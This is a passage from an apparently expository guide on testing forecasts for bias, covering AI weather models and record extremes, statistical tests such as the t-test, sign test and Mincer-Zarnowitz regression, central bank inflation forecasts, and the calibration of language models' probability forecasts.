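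CUSP also contains yes/no questions about altered claims, which stand in for advances that did not happen. GPT-5.4 leaned toward "yes" on the yes/no questions, which is hard to reconcile with a general pessimism about science. But the altered claims are edited versions of real findings, so they are a poor substitute for goals that researchers were pursuing and had not yet reached.

Wu and colleagues have also started a live set of questions, the Time Capsule. One asked when AI agents would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. Agents reached it in May 2026, earlier than every model had predicted. Even a live set needs caution, because the first questions to resolve are the ones whose events came early. Scoring the set before every question has resolved will therefore make the predicted dates look too late.

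A fair test would fix a list of possible advances beforehand and ask for the chance that each arrives by certain dates. On each date, researchers would count every advance on the list, including those that had not arrived. If a model gave an average chance of 30% for June 2027 and 45% of the advances arrived by then, it expected progress later than it came. Human experts should forecast the same list, to show whether the bias is specific to AI. In CUSP's comparison on 100 AI advances, people dated the advances more accurately than GPT-4o did, but the score doesn't show whether the dates were too early or too late, and the participants answered after many of the events had happened.

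### Record heat, cold and wind

AI weather models seem to underpredict extremes. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It used cases from 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for the place and month, including some 163,000 heat records, counting each grid cell and time separately. The AI models had larger errors than HRES. Their forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The researchers concluded that the models forecast poorly beyond the range of their training data. An earlier version, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*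 (2025), reports the same study and should not count as separate evidence.

But the ideal forecast in the worked example also has errors that grow in proportion to the outcome. The AI models were trained to minimise squared or absolute error, so their forecasts tend toward the middle of the distribution and leave out variation they cannot predict. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, including extremes, which gives it an advantage when only record-breaking events are scored.

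Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and ran other checks. HRES was still more accurate than GraphCast, one of the AI models, in cases where both had forecast a record. It was also better at distinguishing records from other cases. These checks suggest a real weakness in the AI models, though the first covers far fewer cases and measures only the size of the errors, not their direction.

Counting how often each model forecasts a record across all cases avoids selecting cases by outcome. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 2022 in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* The table shows their results for heat records. For comparison, it also includes the ideal forecast from the worked example, where any value above 2 counts as a record.

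| | Records forecast per record observed | Observed records missed | Forecast records that did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.52 | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 0.60 | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 0.38 | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.37 | 82% | 50% |
| Ideal forecast in the example | 0.29 | 82% | 36% |

All three AI models forecast too few heat records, but so does the ideal forecast. Only 2.3% of its values exceed 2, compared with 7.9% of outcomes, because it leaves out the noise. We should therefore expect a low count from a good forecast of the mean. The low count still matters in practice, since a weather service that issued a warning only when GraphCast's forecast exceeded the record would miss most records.

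The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. HRES generally had the smallest squared error on observed records, but it did considerably worse than the AI models at longer lead times on a measure that also penalises false alarms. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models provided roughly the same information about records and differed mostly in how often and how strongly they forecast extremes.

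Probability forecasts allow a cleaner test, because an ideal forecaster's stated chances of a record should add up to about the number of records that occur. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, applied this test to record heat over land in 2022, with thresholds fixed in advance from historical data. The number of records that occurred was 0.97 times the number expected from the forecasts of the AI model WeatherNext 2. Another AI model, WeatherGen, was almost as close. The ratio was 1.48 for the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, so here the physics-based system forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues had thought probabilistic AI models would probably share the weakness of other AI models, since they learn from the same historical data, but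 these two did not for heat in 2022.

This result does not show that GraphCast and similar models, which give a single value, are unbiased. To test whether they are biased as forecasts of the mean, researchers could take all cases where a model forecasts a temperature near or above the record and check whether the observed temperatures were higher than the forecasts on average. They would need to allow for any general cold bias, such as the slight one Zhang and colleagues found in GraphCast over all of 2020. Forecasts of wind and cold also need a test like the one Wessel and colleagues ran for heat. For wind, the three AI models in the comparison by Biegert and colleagues forecast only 0.15 to 0.27 records for each one observed, and these counts cannot show how much of the shortfall is bias.

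## Testing whether the average error is zero

With a named target and a clean record, an auditor can test whether the mean error is further from zero than chance would explain. For forecasts of the mean, the usual tool is the one-sample t-test, which divides the mean error by its standard error:

t = ME / (s / √n)

The t-statistic is the mean error divided by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the errors and n is their number. The standard error estimates how much the mean error would vary between records of the same length. Suppose 100 errors have a mean of +0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 0.15, so t is 2.0. If the errors are independent, an unbiased system would produce a t at least this far from zero about 5% of the time, so the result is borderline at the conventional 5% level.

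Economists often run the same test by regressing the error on a constant, e = δ + noise, and checking whether δ is zero. They call this the Holden-Peel test. The estimate of δ is the mean error, so the only advantage of the regression is that standard software can calculate standard errors for records whose errors are not independent.

For forecasts of the median, the sign test counts how many are too high instead of averaging the errors. If the forecasts are unbiased, that count should follow the same distribution as the number of heads in as many fair coin tosses. If 60 of 100 forecasts are too high, the p-value (the chance of a count at least this lopsided from an unbiased system) is 0.057, and if 61 are too high, it is 0.035.

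The same count works for other quantiles. If the software orders the 75% quantile of demand, the bakery should have bread left on about 75 days in 100. If it has bread left on only 65 days, the count is 2.3 standard deviations too low, which is good evidence that the software orders too little. Counting also works when the shop sells out. Nobody knows how many more loaves it could have sold, so the size of the error is unknown, but the sign test needs only the fact that the bread ran out.

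Choosing the wrong test can make a good forecast look biased. Across 100 repairs, the perfect median forecast in the earlier example would usually pass the sign test and fail the t-test.

### When high and low forecasts are wrong in opposite directions

The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression checks the whole range of forecasts by regressing the outcome on the forecast:

y = α + βf + noise

If the forecasts are right on average at every level, the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. If instead the intercept is 1, the slope is 0.5 and the average forecast is 2, the average outcome is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the mean error is zero and the t-test detects no bias. But forecasts of 4 are too high by 1 on average, because the outcome then averages 3, and forecasts of 0 are too low by 1, because the outcome then averages 1.

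The auditor should test the intercept and slope together, usually with a Wald test, which measures how far the pair lies from (0, 1). Testing each alone can mislead because the sampling errors in the two estimates tend to have opposite signs.

The outcome must be on the left of the regression equation. For the ideal forecaster in the previous section, who knew the signal but not the noise, regressing the outcome on the forecast gives a slope of 1, but regressing the forecast on the outcome gives 0.5, because the second regression sorts cases by outcome and so repeats the forecaster's dilemma.

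Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. If this randomness accounts for a fifth of the variance of the forecasts, a slope that would have been 1 falls to 0.8. This is a fault in the single answers, but averaging repeated answers would remove most of it. The auditor therefore has to test either single answers or averages, depending on which people use.

### Errors that are not independent

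The t of 2.0 assumed that every error brings new information. But a model that underestimates inflation this month will often do so next month, for the same reason. Suppose neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. In a long record, the variance of the mean error is then

(s² / n) × (1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …)) = 3s² / n

The 100 errors carry only as much information about the average error as about 33 independent ones would. The standard error therefore rises from 0.15 to 0.26 and t falls from 2.0 to about 1.15, so the evidence of bias is weak.

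Autocorrelation-robust standard errors make this adjustment using correlations estimated from the record. The common Newey-West version gives less weight to correlations between errors further apart and ignores those beyond a chosen number of steps, or lags. With too few lags, the standard error is too small. In the example, even if the correlations were known exactly, four lags would give a t-statistic of about 1.34 and twelve would give about 1.22. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses twelve lags in a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression of monthly figures for year-on-year inflation, where neighbouring figures share eleven months of price changes.

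Overlapping horizons make forecast errors correlated even when the forecaster does nothing wrong. If a model forecasts inflation a year ahead every month, a sudden rise in oil prices can cause errors in a year's worth of forecasts at once. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, account for this by generating 10,000 artificial records whose errors overlap in the same way but cannot be predicted, then checking how often chance alone matches the real result.

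Clustered standard errors account for forecasts that share an outcome or a shock. They allow any correlation within a cluster, such as all forecasts of one inflation release, and assume that different clusters are independent. The adjustment can be large. If 720 hourly forecasts of the same release have errors that correlate at 0.9, they provide only as much information about the average error as about 1.1 independent errors. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, a study of inflation forecasts by GPT-4 Turbo, avoid the problem by averaging each month's hourly answers before scoring them. With only a dozen periods or clusters, both kinds of robust standard error are unreliable and tend to be too small.

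### What a non-significant result leaves open

A short record will often miss a real bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of size δ at the 5% level, an auditor needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / δ)²

independent errors. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the margin that raises the chance of passing it to 80%. With s = 1.5 and δ = 0.30, n is 196, or more than 16 years of monthly forecasts. If the errors are correlated as above, it is 588, or 49 years. A record worth 33 independent errors would detect this bias only about one time in five.

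A t-statistic of 1.15 does not show that the system is unbiased, because the 95% interval for the bias runs from about −0.2 to +0.8. A vendor who reported only "no significant bias" would omit that the data are compatible with a bias as large as +0.8.

An equivalence test can support a claim that any bias is small. The auditor first states a tolerance, the largest bias that would not matter in use, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In practice, the 90% interval for the mean error must lie entirely within the tolerance. (It is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

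With 100 independent errors, the interval in the example runs from +0.05 to +0.55, so the system fails with a tolerance of 0.5 and passes with a tolerance of 0.6. With the 0.6 tolerance, the auditor can report both that the system is probably biased and that the bias is too small to matter. The tolerance has to be based on the consequences of error and written down before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, someone might choose 0.6 so that the system passes. Smaller tolerances require more data. Even a system with no bias needs about 214 independent errors to have an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 0.30.

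### Testing groups of cases

Opposite biases can cancel, so auditors also test groups separately. If they test 20 groups of an unbiased system at the 5% level, and the groups are independent, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here requires a p-value below 0.0025, or a t of about 3. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses less. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. (Repeating a test as new data arrive also adds false alarms, which the section on monitoring takes up.)

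Correction makes small biases harder to find. With the Bonferroni threshold, detecting a bias of 0.30 takes about 373 independent errors in each group instead of 196, so it is better to name a few groups in advance.

A significant result in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. Suppose the mean error is +0.40 on weekdays and +0.20 at weekends, each with a standard error of 0.15. Only the weekday figure is significant, but the difference of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.21 and could easily be due to chance.

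### The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts

Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, applied these tests to the bank's forecasts of half-yearly inflation from 1999 to 2024. They tested each horizon separately, because errors at different horizons tend to move together, and used Newey-West standard errors. They define the error as outcome minus forecast, so the table reverses their signs.

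| Quarters ahead | Number of forecasts | Mean error, in percentage points | p-value, mean error zero | Slope | p-value, intercept 0 and slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | +0.08 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 36 | +0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 42 | +0.23 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 25 | +0.30 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 26 | −0.13 | 0.76 | 0.42 | below 0.01 |

No mean error is significant at the 5% level. But the standard error three quarters ahead is 0.47, so the data are compatible with forecasts that are on average more than a percentage point too high, which is a lot for a bank with a 2% inflation target.

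The forecasts for four quarters ahead resemble the worked example above. Their mean error is near zero, but the regression line has an intercept of 1.56 and a slope of 0.42. A forecast of 2% was followed by inflation of about 2.4% on average, and a forecast of 3.5% by about 3.0%. These forecasts varied little, so a few unusual years could strongly affect the slope.

Seong and Lee suspected that the Bank's forecasts were biased toward its inflation target, which was 3% until 2015 and has been 2% since. They split the forecasts by whether inflation was above or below the target when the Bank made them. This split is fair because it doesn't depend on later information, unlike a split by recessions, which statisticians date afterwards. At one and three quarters ahead, the forecasts were too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above. These opposite biases partly cancelled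 in the overall mean. A joint test that both groups had zero mean error gave p-values below 0.001 at these two horizons, which remain significant after correcting for testing five horizons.

I would not take those p-values at face value.

 At three quarters ahead, one group has 15 forecasts and the other has 10, and the errors kept the same sign for years at a time. Most of the evidence comes from a few episodes, such as the low inflation of 2013–2016 and the surge of 2021–2022, and robust standard errors tend to be too small in such short records. The lean toward the target is still plausible. Seong and Lee cite Granziera and colleagues, who found the same pattern in the European Central Bank's forecasts. (A central bank also influences the inflation it forecasts, a problem for a later section.)

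### What tests of AI forecasts have found

Studies of language models have found both forecasts that are biased on average and errors that depend on recent data. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. Over 10,000 cases, its forecasts averaged 2.2% and the actual returns 1.15%, a mean error of about +1.05 percentage points a month, partly because the model rarely predicted a loss.

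The 10,000 cases come from only 100 different months, and stocks tend to rise and fall together. If the average return of the sampled stocks has a standard deviation of 5 points from month to month, the standard error is about 0.5 points, and the 95% interval for the average error runs from roughly +0.1 to +2.0. GPT-4o's forecasts were also well above the past returns it was given, which averaged 1.4%, and this comparison is less affected by luck.

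Other researchers test whether a forecaster overreacts to news. They compare two forecasts of the same outcome, one made before the latest figure arrived and one after, and regress the later forecast's error on the revision:

e = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

A positive b means overreaction, because forecasts that were raised end up too high and forecasts that were lowered end up too low. The mean error can be zero all the while. (Most papers subtract the forecast from the outcome, so for them overreaction is negative.)

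Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran this test on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model. The model was given 40 values of an artificial series and forecast the next two, then received one new value each round. The series ranged from pure noise, where past values don't help predict future ones, to a random walk, where the best forecast is the latest value. The table gives b for these two extremes. A positive b means overreaction.

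| | Pure noise | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.456 | 0.260 |
| Told to be a rational investor | 0.472 | 0.255 |
| Warned against extrapolating | 0.438 | 0.150 |
| Fine-tuned on the best forecasts | 0.073 | 0.027 |

The prompts had little effect, except that the warning helped with the random walk. After fine-tuning (further training on examples), b was no longer significant for any series. For pure noise, the 95% interval for b runs from about −0.02 to +0.17, which rules out overreaction as strong as before but not milder overreaction.

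The coefficient shows the direction of the fault better than its size. With pure noise, any movement in the forecasts is a mistake. If the old and new forecasts vary equally, b is exactly 0.5 whether they move by a hundredth of a point or by twenty points. A value of 0.456 therefore does not mean the model's forecasts were badly wrong.

Larger models may do better. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found on a similar task that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made forecasts close to the rational ones, while smaller models overestimated how persistent the series was. These models all date from 2023–24, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current models behave.

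Overreaction also depends on the setting. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated an experiment that measures how much of the latest surprise a forecaster carries into the next forecast. The best share to carry over was 0 in a stable setting and 0.94 in an unstable one. People averaged 0.59 and 0.89, so they overreacted in the first and underreacted in the second. The paper found that language models erred in the same directions but reacted less than people in both settings.

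Live records of economic forecasts are still too short for firm conclusions. In the live test by Zhao and colleagues, all four models missed three sharp reversals in the same direction. For example, US industrial production fell by 0.5% in March 2026, but the models had forecast rises of 0.15% to 0.30%. However, the researchers picked these cases because of their outcomes, and four models that miss the same release do not provide four independent errors. Zhao and colleagues also report that GPT-5 tended to underestimate housing figures. The inflation record has only five scored months, so the mean error must exceed 1.24 standard deviations to be significant.

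Backtests offer more data, but leakage of outcomes into the training data can hide a model's bias. Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for live inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025 and found them inaccurate and slow to respond to changes in inflation. The model's backtested estimates, however, had followed inflation closely up to about April 2023, when its training data may have ended, so a test of bias on those earlier years would mostly have tested the model's memory.

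In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) had language models play the members of a panel of US economists. The simulated panel was often more accurate than the real one on growth and unemployment, which the researchers attribute partly to avoiding human biases. Absolute errors cannot confirm this because they don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. The models also relied heavily on the real panel's previous median forecast. Without it, their mean absolute error for growth rose by between 53% and 757%. The models could therefore have picked up some of the panel's bias from that forecast.

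Purpose-built machine-learning models can be trained using only data from before each forecast, which makes their long records easier to trust. *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes such a model by Bianchi, Lee, Ludvigson and Ma. From 2005 to 2023, stock analysts consistently overestimated the growth of company earnings. The model's forecasts were 63% more accurate and followed the falls during recessions more closely, though with some delay.

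### Predictable errors from a sensible method

Regularisation, a technique that makes machine-learning models more accurate, can also cause them to fail these tests. It shrinks a model's estimates toward zero so that the model reacts less to chance patterns in its training data. Suppose the true effect of a signal is 1, and an unbiased estimate of it has a variance of 0.25. Multiplying the estimate by 0.8 cuts the variance to 0.16 and adds a squared bias of 0.2² = 0.04, so the mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

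A model whose forecasts are four-fifths of what they should be makes predictable errors. When it should raise a forecast by 10, it raises it by only 8, leaving it 2 too low. The revision test gives b = −0.25, which looks like underreaction, and the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 1.25. The mean error is still zero if the forecasts average zero.

Frank, Gao and Yang (2025) argue in *Behavioral Machine Learning?* that researchers are too quick to treat such results as signs of faulty psychology. Their machine-learning forecasts of company earnings had a mean squared error 7% lower than that of human analysts from 1986 to 2019. Yet the forecasts showed strong overreaction at two years ahead and almost none at one year. When Frank and colleagues varied the strength of the regularisation, b changed in the direction their theory predicted, which is good evidence that the forecasting method affects the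 test result.

Regularisation pushes forecasts toward underreaction, so it cannot explain the overreaction at two years. In the theory, the overreaction comes from noise in the signals, which the forecaster mistakes for news. But the forecaster in the model uses only the latest signal. A forecaster who also made the best use of earlier signals would filter out more of the noise, and would pass the test if there were no regularisation. The overreaction in the theory therefore comes partly from ignoring available information, which is what the test is meant to detect.

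The cause of a bias matters less in an audit than in psychology, because a forecast that is predictably too low is biased whether the reason is regularisation or stubbornness. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, since removing the regularisation could make the forecasts worse.

### Whether a past bias continues

Eva and Winkler tested whether correcting for biases found in past forecasts would have improved later ones. They used surveys of US professional forecasters, starting with at least 40 quarters of data. Each quarter they estimated the bias from the errors known so far, corrected the next forecast, and compared its squared error with that of the original. For most of the biases that economists had reported, the correction didn't improve the forecasts and often made them worse. One exception was a mean bias in interest rate forecasts.

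Eva and Winkler accept that such a test can miss real biases. In the example at the start of this section, a true bias of 0.30 adds 0.09 to a mean squared error of 2.34. Correcting it with an estimate from 100 independent errors would lower that error by about 0.07, or 3%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Eva and Winkler think it more likely, though, that the biases changed over time.

The bias is even more likely to change when the forecasts come from AI systems, because developers replace these systems every few months. An auditor with a reasonably long record of one version's forecasts can estimate the bias from the first half and check whether subtracting it reduces the squared error in the second half. If the record is too short for that, the estimate describes the forecasts already made but is weak evidence about the next ones.

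## Testing probability forecasts for over- and under-estimation

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, and only ever gives one of three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Questions | Resolved "yes" | Share "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 38% | 250 | 75 | 30% |
| 62% | 250 | 175 | 70% |

The mean error is the average stated probability minus the share of questions that resolved "yes", which here is 0.38 − 0.30 = +0.08. The individual errors have a standard deviation of about 0.40. If the questions are independent, the standard error is 0.013, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for the mean error. The t-test works for probability forecasts as it does for point forecasts, but the sign test doesn't. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is too high when the answer is "no", so the number of forecasts that were too high is just the number of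 "no" answers.

A reliability diagram shows which probabilities are too high and which are too low. It plots the stated probability horizontally and the share of "yes" outcomes vertically, so a calibrated forecaster's points fall on the diagonal. This model's first two points lie 16 and 8 percentage points below the diagonal, and its third lies 8 points above. Its forecasts are too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, a pattern that the mean error of +0.08 does not show.

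Real forecasts take many values, so the auditor groups them into bins, such as 50–60%, and each bin needs enough questions. In Spiro's diagram for Claude Sonnet, the spike in the 50–60% bin comes from only three questions, all of which resolved "yes".

### Intercept and slope

A logistic calibration regression summarises the diagram in two numbers. It works with log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below:

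logit(P(y = 1)) = a + b × logit(f)

A calibrated forecaster has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. The slope has no effect at a forecast of 50%, so the intercept alone determines how often those forecasts come true. If a is −0.5, they come true 38% of the time, so they are too high. A slope above 1 means that forecasts are too close to 50%. For example, if a is 0 and b is 2, forecasts of 70% come true 84% of the time. A slope below 1 means that forecasts are too far from 50%. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, forecasts of 70% come true only 60% of the time.

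For the model above, the regression gives an intercept of −0.05 and a slope of 1.95, with standard errors of about 0.09 and 0.13. The model's 50% forecasts show no detectable over- or underestimation, but its other forecasts are much too close to 50%.

Authors often call a slope below 1 overconfidence, but Spiro uses the word for forecasts near 50% that come true less than half the time, a bias that the intercept measures. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which fits the same regression to judgements about images of cells, uses clearer terms: over- or under-prediction for the intercept, and over- or under-extremity for the slope.

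Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the regression cannot use them unchanged. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, avoided this problem in a study of prediction markets by keeping only prices between 5 and 95 cents. Dropping a language model's most extreme answers could exclude its worst errors from the test, so an auditor would do better to move them to, say, 1% and 99%, and check whether other limits change the result.

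Overestimates on some questions can also cancel underestimates on others in a single intercept. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds a separate offset to the intercept for each of nine question sources, so that bias on one source can be detected even if another source has the opposite bias.

### What the usual scores leave out

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps in the reliability diagram without their signs:

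ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |f̄ₖ − ōₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in bin k, N the total, f̄ₖ the bin's average forecast and ōₖ its share of "yes" answers. For the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.12. ECE is never smaller than the size of the mean error, and the two are equal when no two bins have errors in opposite directions. Chance inflates ECE, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 568 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins would still have an ECE of about 0.04.

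The Brier score contains calibration as one part of three. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set out the standard split, the Murphy decomposition:

Brier = ō(1 − ō) + Σ (nₖ/N)(f̄ₖ − ōₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(ōₖ − ō)²

where ō is the overall share of "yes" answers. The formula is exact when all forecasts in a bin are the same. Its first term, uncertainty, depends only on the questions. The next, reliability, is the average squared gap in the diagram, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution, which the formula subtracts, measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. For the example, the Brier score is 0.21 + 0.016 − 0.06 = 0.166.

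The reliability term of the Brier score squares the errors, so it doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low. It still sets an upper limit on the size of the bias, because it is always at least as large as the squared mean error. If reliability is 0.0025, the mean error is at most 5 percentage points in either direction. This limit is weak, since even a bias of 8 points in the same direction on every question would add only 0.0064 to the Brier score.

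A forecaster who answers every question with the overall share of "yes" outcomes is unbiased, because the mean error is zero, but nearly useless, because the forecasts have no resolution. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used this forecaster as the baseline for six models answering questions from the prediction market Polymarket without web search. On questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, the baseline scored 0.216 and four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.1 beat the baseline by 0.033, which equals its resolution minus its reliability term. A calibrated model with a resolution of 0.033 and a badly calibrated one with a resolution of 0.08 could both have this advantage, so the advantage alone doesn't show whether a model is well calibrated.

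Absolute error is worse than uninformative about direction, because it rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of x has an expected absolute error of

0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has only 0.30. The expected Brier score for a forecast of x is (x − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is 0.21 for the honest forecast and 0.30 for the exaggerated one. Unlike absolute error, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief (provided the report does not affect the outcome). On a set of questions that each have a 30% chance of resolving "yes", a model that always answered 0 would get the best expected absolute error, even though its forecasts would be too low by 0.30 on average.

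### Three older models on 568 questions

The first of Spiro's three studies reports signed errors and Brier scores for models' forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions. The questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, and each had at least 20 human forecasters. Spiro gave each model the question and its background and asked for a single probability.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus community |
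|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 | not given |
| ECE | 0.115 | 0.079 | 0.149 | not given |
| Brier score, all 568 | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 unflagged | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |

The mean errors are too large to be chance. GPT-4o's standard error is about 0.017 if the questions are independent, which gives a 95% interval of +0.08 to +0.15. Each model's ECE is also close to its mean error, so most of the miscalibration ran in one direction. GPT-4o's ECE is slightly smaller than its mean error, which should be impossible. This may be because Spiro compared outcomes with the middle of each bin instead of the average forecast in it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three results don't independently confirm each other.

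Spiro's check for leakage flagged a question when all three models gave the right answer with more than 95% confidence. This caught 154 questions, but some of them were probably easy. The community forecast before the answers existed, and the published scores imply that its Brier score was about 0.04 on the flagged questions and 0.10 on the rest. Removing questions that the models got right makes the models look worse, so the scores on the other 414 probably understate their forecasting skill, while the scores on all 568 probably overstate it.

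Spiro gives mean errors only for the full set. If the errors on flagged questions were close to zero, as the rule requires, GPT-4o's mean error on the rest was roughly +0.16. The scores do not quite fit the rule, because with every flagged error below 0.05, GPT-4o's score on the full set should be about 0.177, not 0.183. The figures are good evidence that these three models overestimated on these questions, but weak evidence about their successors.

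### Whether models favour "yes"

A positive mean error on yes/no questions looks like a preference for answering "yes", but it need not be one. Suppose a model knows the true probability p of each event and moves it 40% of the way to 50%:

f = p + 0.4(0.5 − p) = 0.6p + 0.2

The model at the start of this section treats "yes" and "no" alike, reporting 26%, 38% and 62% when the true probabilities are 10%, 30% and 70%. But if the true probabilities average 0.30, its forecasts average 0.38, a mean error of +0.08.

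Question sets with a low share of "yes" answers are common. Le found that 38% of all contracts on the US exchange Kalshi resolved "yes", as did 24% of weather contracts. Shrinking forecasts toward 50% will produce a positive mean error on any such set.

By contrast, a model that does lean toward "yes", adding 0.5 to the log-odds of every true probability, reports 15.5%, 41.4% and 79.4% on the same questions. The last row of the table shows what would happen if every question were rewritten to ask about the opposite outcome.

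| | Shrinks toward 50% | Leans toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| ECE | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Brier score | 0.166 | 0.157 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| Calibration slope | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Mean error on negated questions | −0.08 | +0.07 |

The regression easily distinguishes the two models, but it cannot prove that a forecaster prefers "yes". A forecaster may weigh the evidence on each question correctly but start from 50%, ignoring that only 30% of such questions resolve "yes". Its odds are then too high by a factor of 7/3 on every question, which gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.85. A preference for "yes" can produce the same slope and intercept.

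Negating questions separates all three cases. If a forecaster neglects the base rate or shrinks toward 50%, its errors change sign when the question does. A preference for "yes" keeps its sign. The auditor can therefore negate a random half of the questions and calculate

lean toward "yes" = (ME on original questions + ME on negated questions) / 2

This is 0 for the shrinking model and about +0.075 for the leaning one. The assignment must be random, so that the two halves have similar questions. The negated wording should also be natural, such as "Will inflation stay below 3%?" A model may misread "Will inflation not reach 3%?", and an auditor could mistake the misreading for a lean.

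By this standard, Spiro's study does not settle what caused the bias it found. Forecasts near 50% usually came true less than half the time, which shrinkage alone would not produce. But the models may have neglected the base rate, and the study had no negated questions to test this.

Studies that used negated questions have found that models tend to favour one answer. Wu and colleagues asked yes/no questions about scientific advances in original and negated forms, found persistent response biases, and corrected the models' accuracy for them. Which answer a model favours seems to depend on the model. On logic questions, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". It also cites a study by Braun, on nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts, in which models favoured "no" in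 English. The results on logic and legal questions are only indirect evidence about forecasts, but they suggest that an auditor has to measure each model's bias separately.

### Calibration of newer systems

Evidence is mixed on whether newer models give probabilities too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose developers adjusted its probabilities using a calibration regression fitted to its output. The adjustment moved the probabilities toward 0 or 1 and improved the Brier score, with the largest gains on forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, so the original forecasts must have been too cautious. But when Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of adjustment on GPT-5.1 with web search in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A regression slope estimated on one system may therefore not apply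 to another.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models with market prices on 150 Kalshi questions. Seven models beat the market when the price was between 40 and 60 cents, but all ten did much worse than the market when the price was below 10 or above 90 cents. Shrinkage could explain this pattern. On the near-certain questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score of −0.69, meaning its Brier score was 69% higher than the market's.

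A model that had the same information as the market but shrank its probabilities 40% of the way toward 50% would do about as badly. If the true chance is 5%, it reports 23%, which raises the expected Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.080, or 68%. Missing information would produce a similar pattern, because a model without the latest news has less basis for extreme probabilities than the market does. Web search helped all ten models most just before the markets closed, so missing news is probably part of the explanation. If a slope fitted to each model's forecasts were close to 1, that would rule out shrinkage as the main cause, but any other result would leave the question open.

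Miscalibration can still be severe in models from 2026. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted an intercept and slope to half of each model's probability judgements and applied them to the other half. This lowered the Brier scores of four models with no special training for the task by 0.077 to 0.102. One of the four, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.200 after the adjustment, so it must have scored at least 0.277 before, worse than answering 50% every time. The scores of three models trained for the task fell by at most 0.007. The size of the improvement shows how much of the error was miscalibration, but only the fitted intercept and slope would show its direction.

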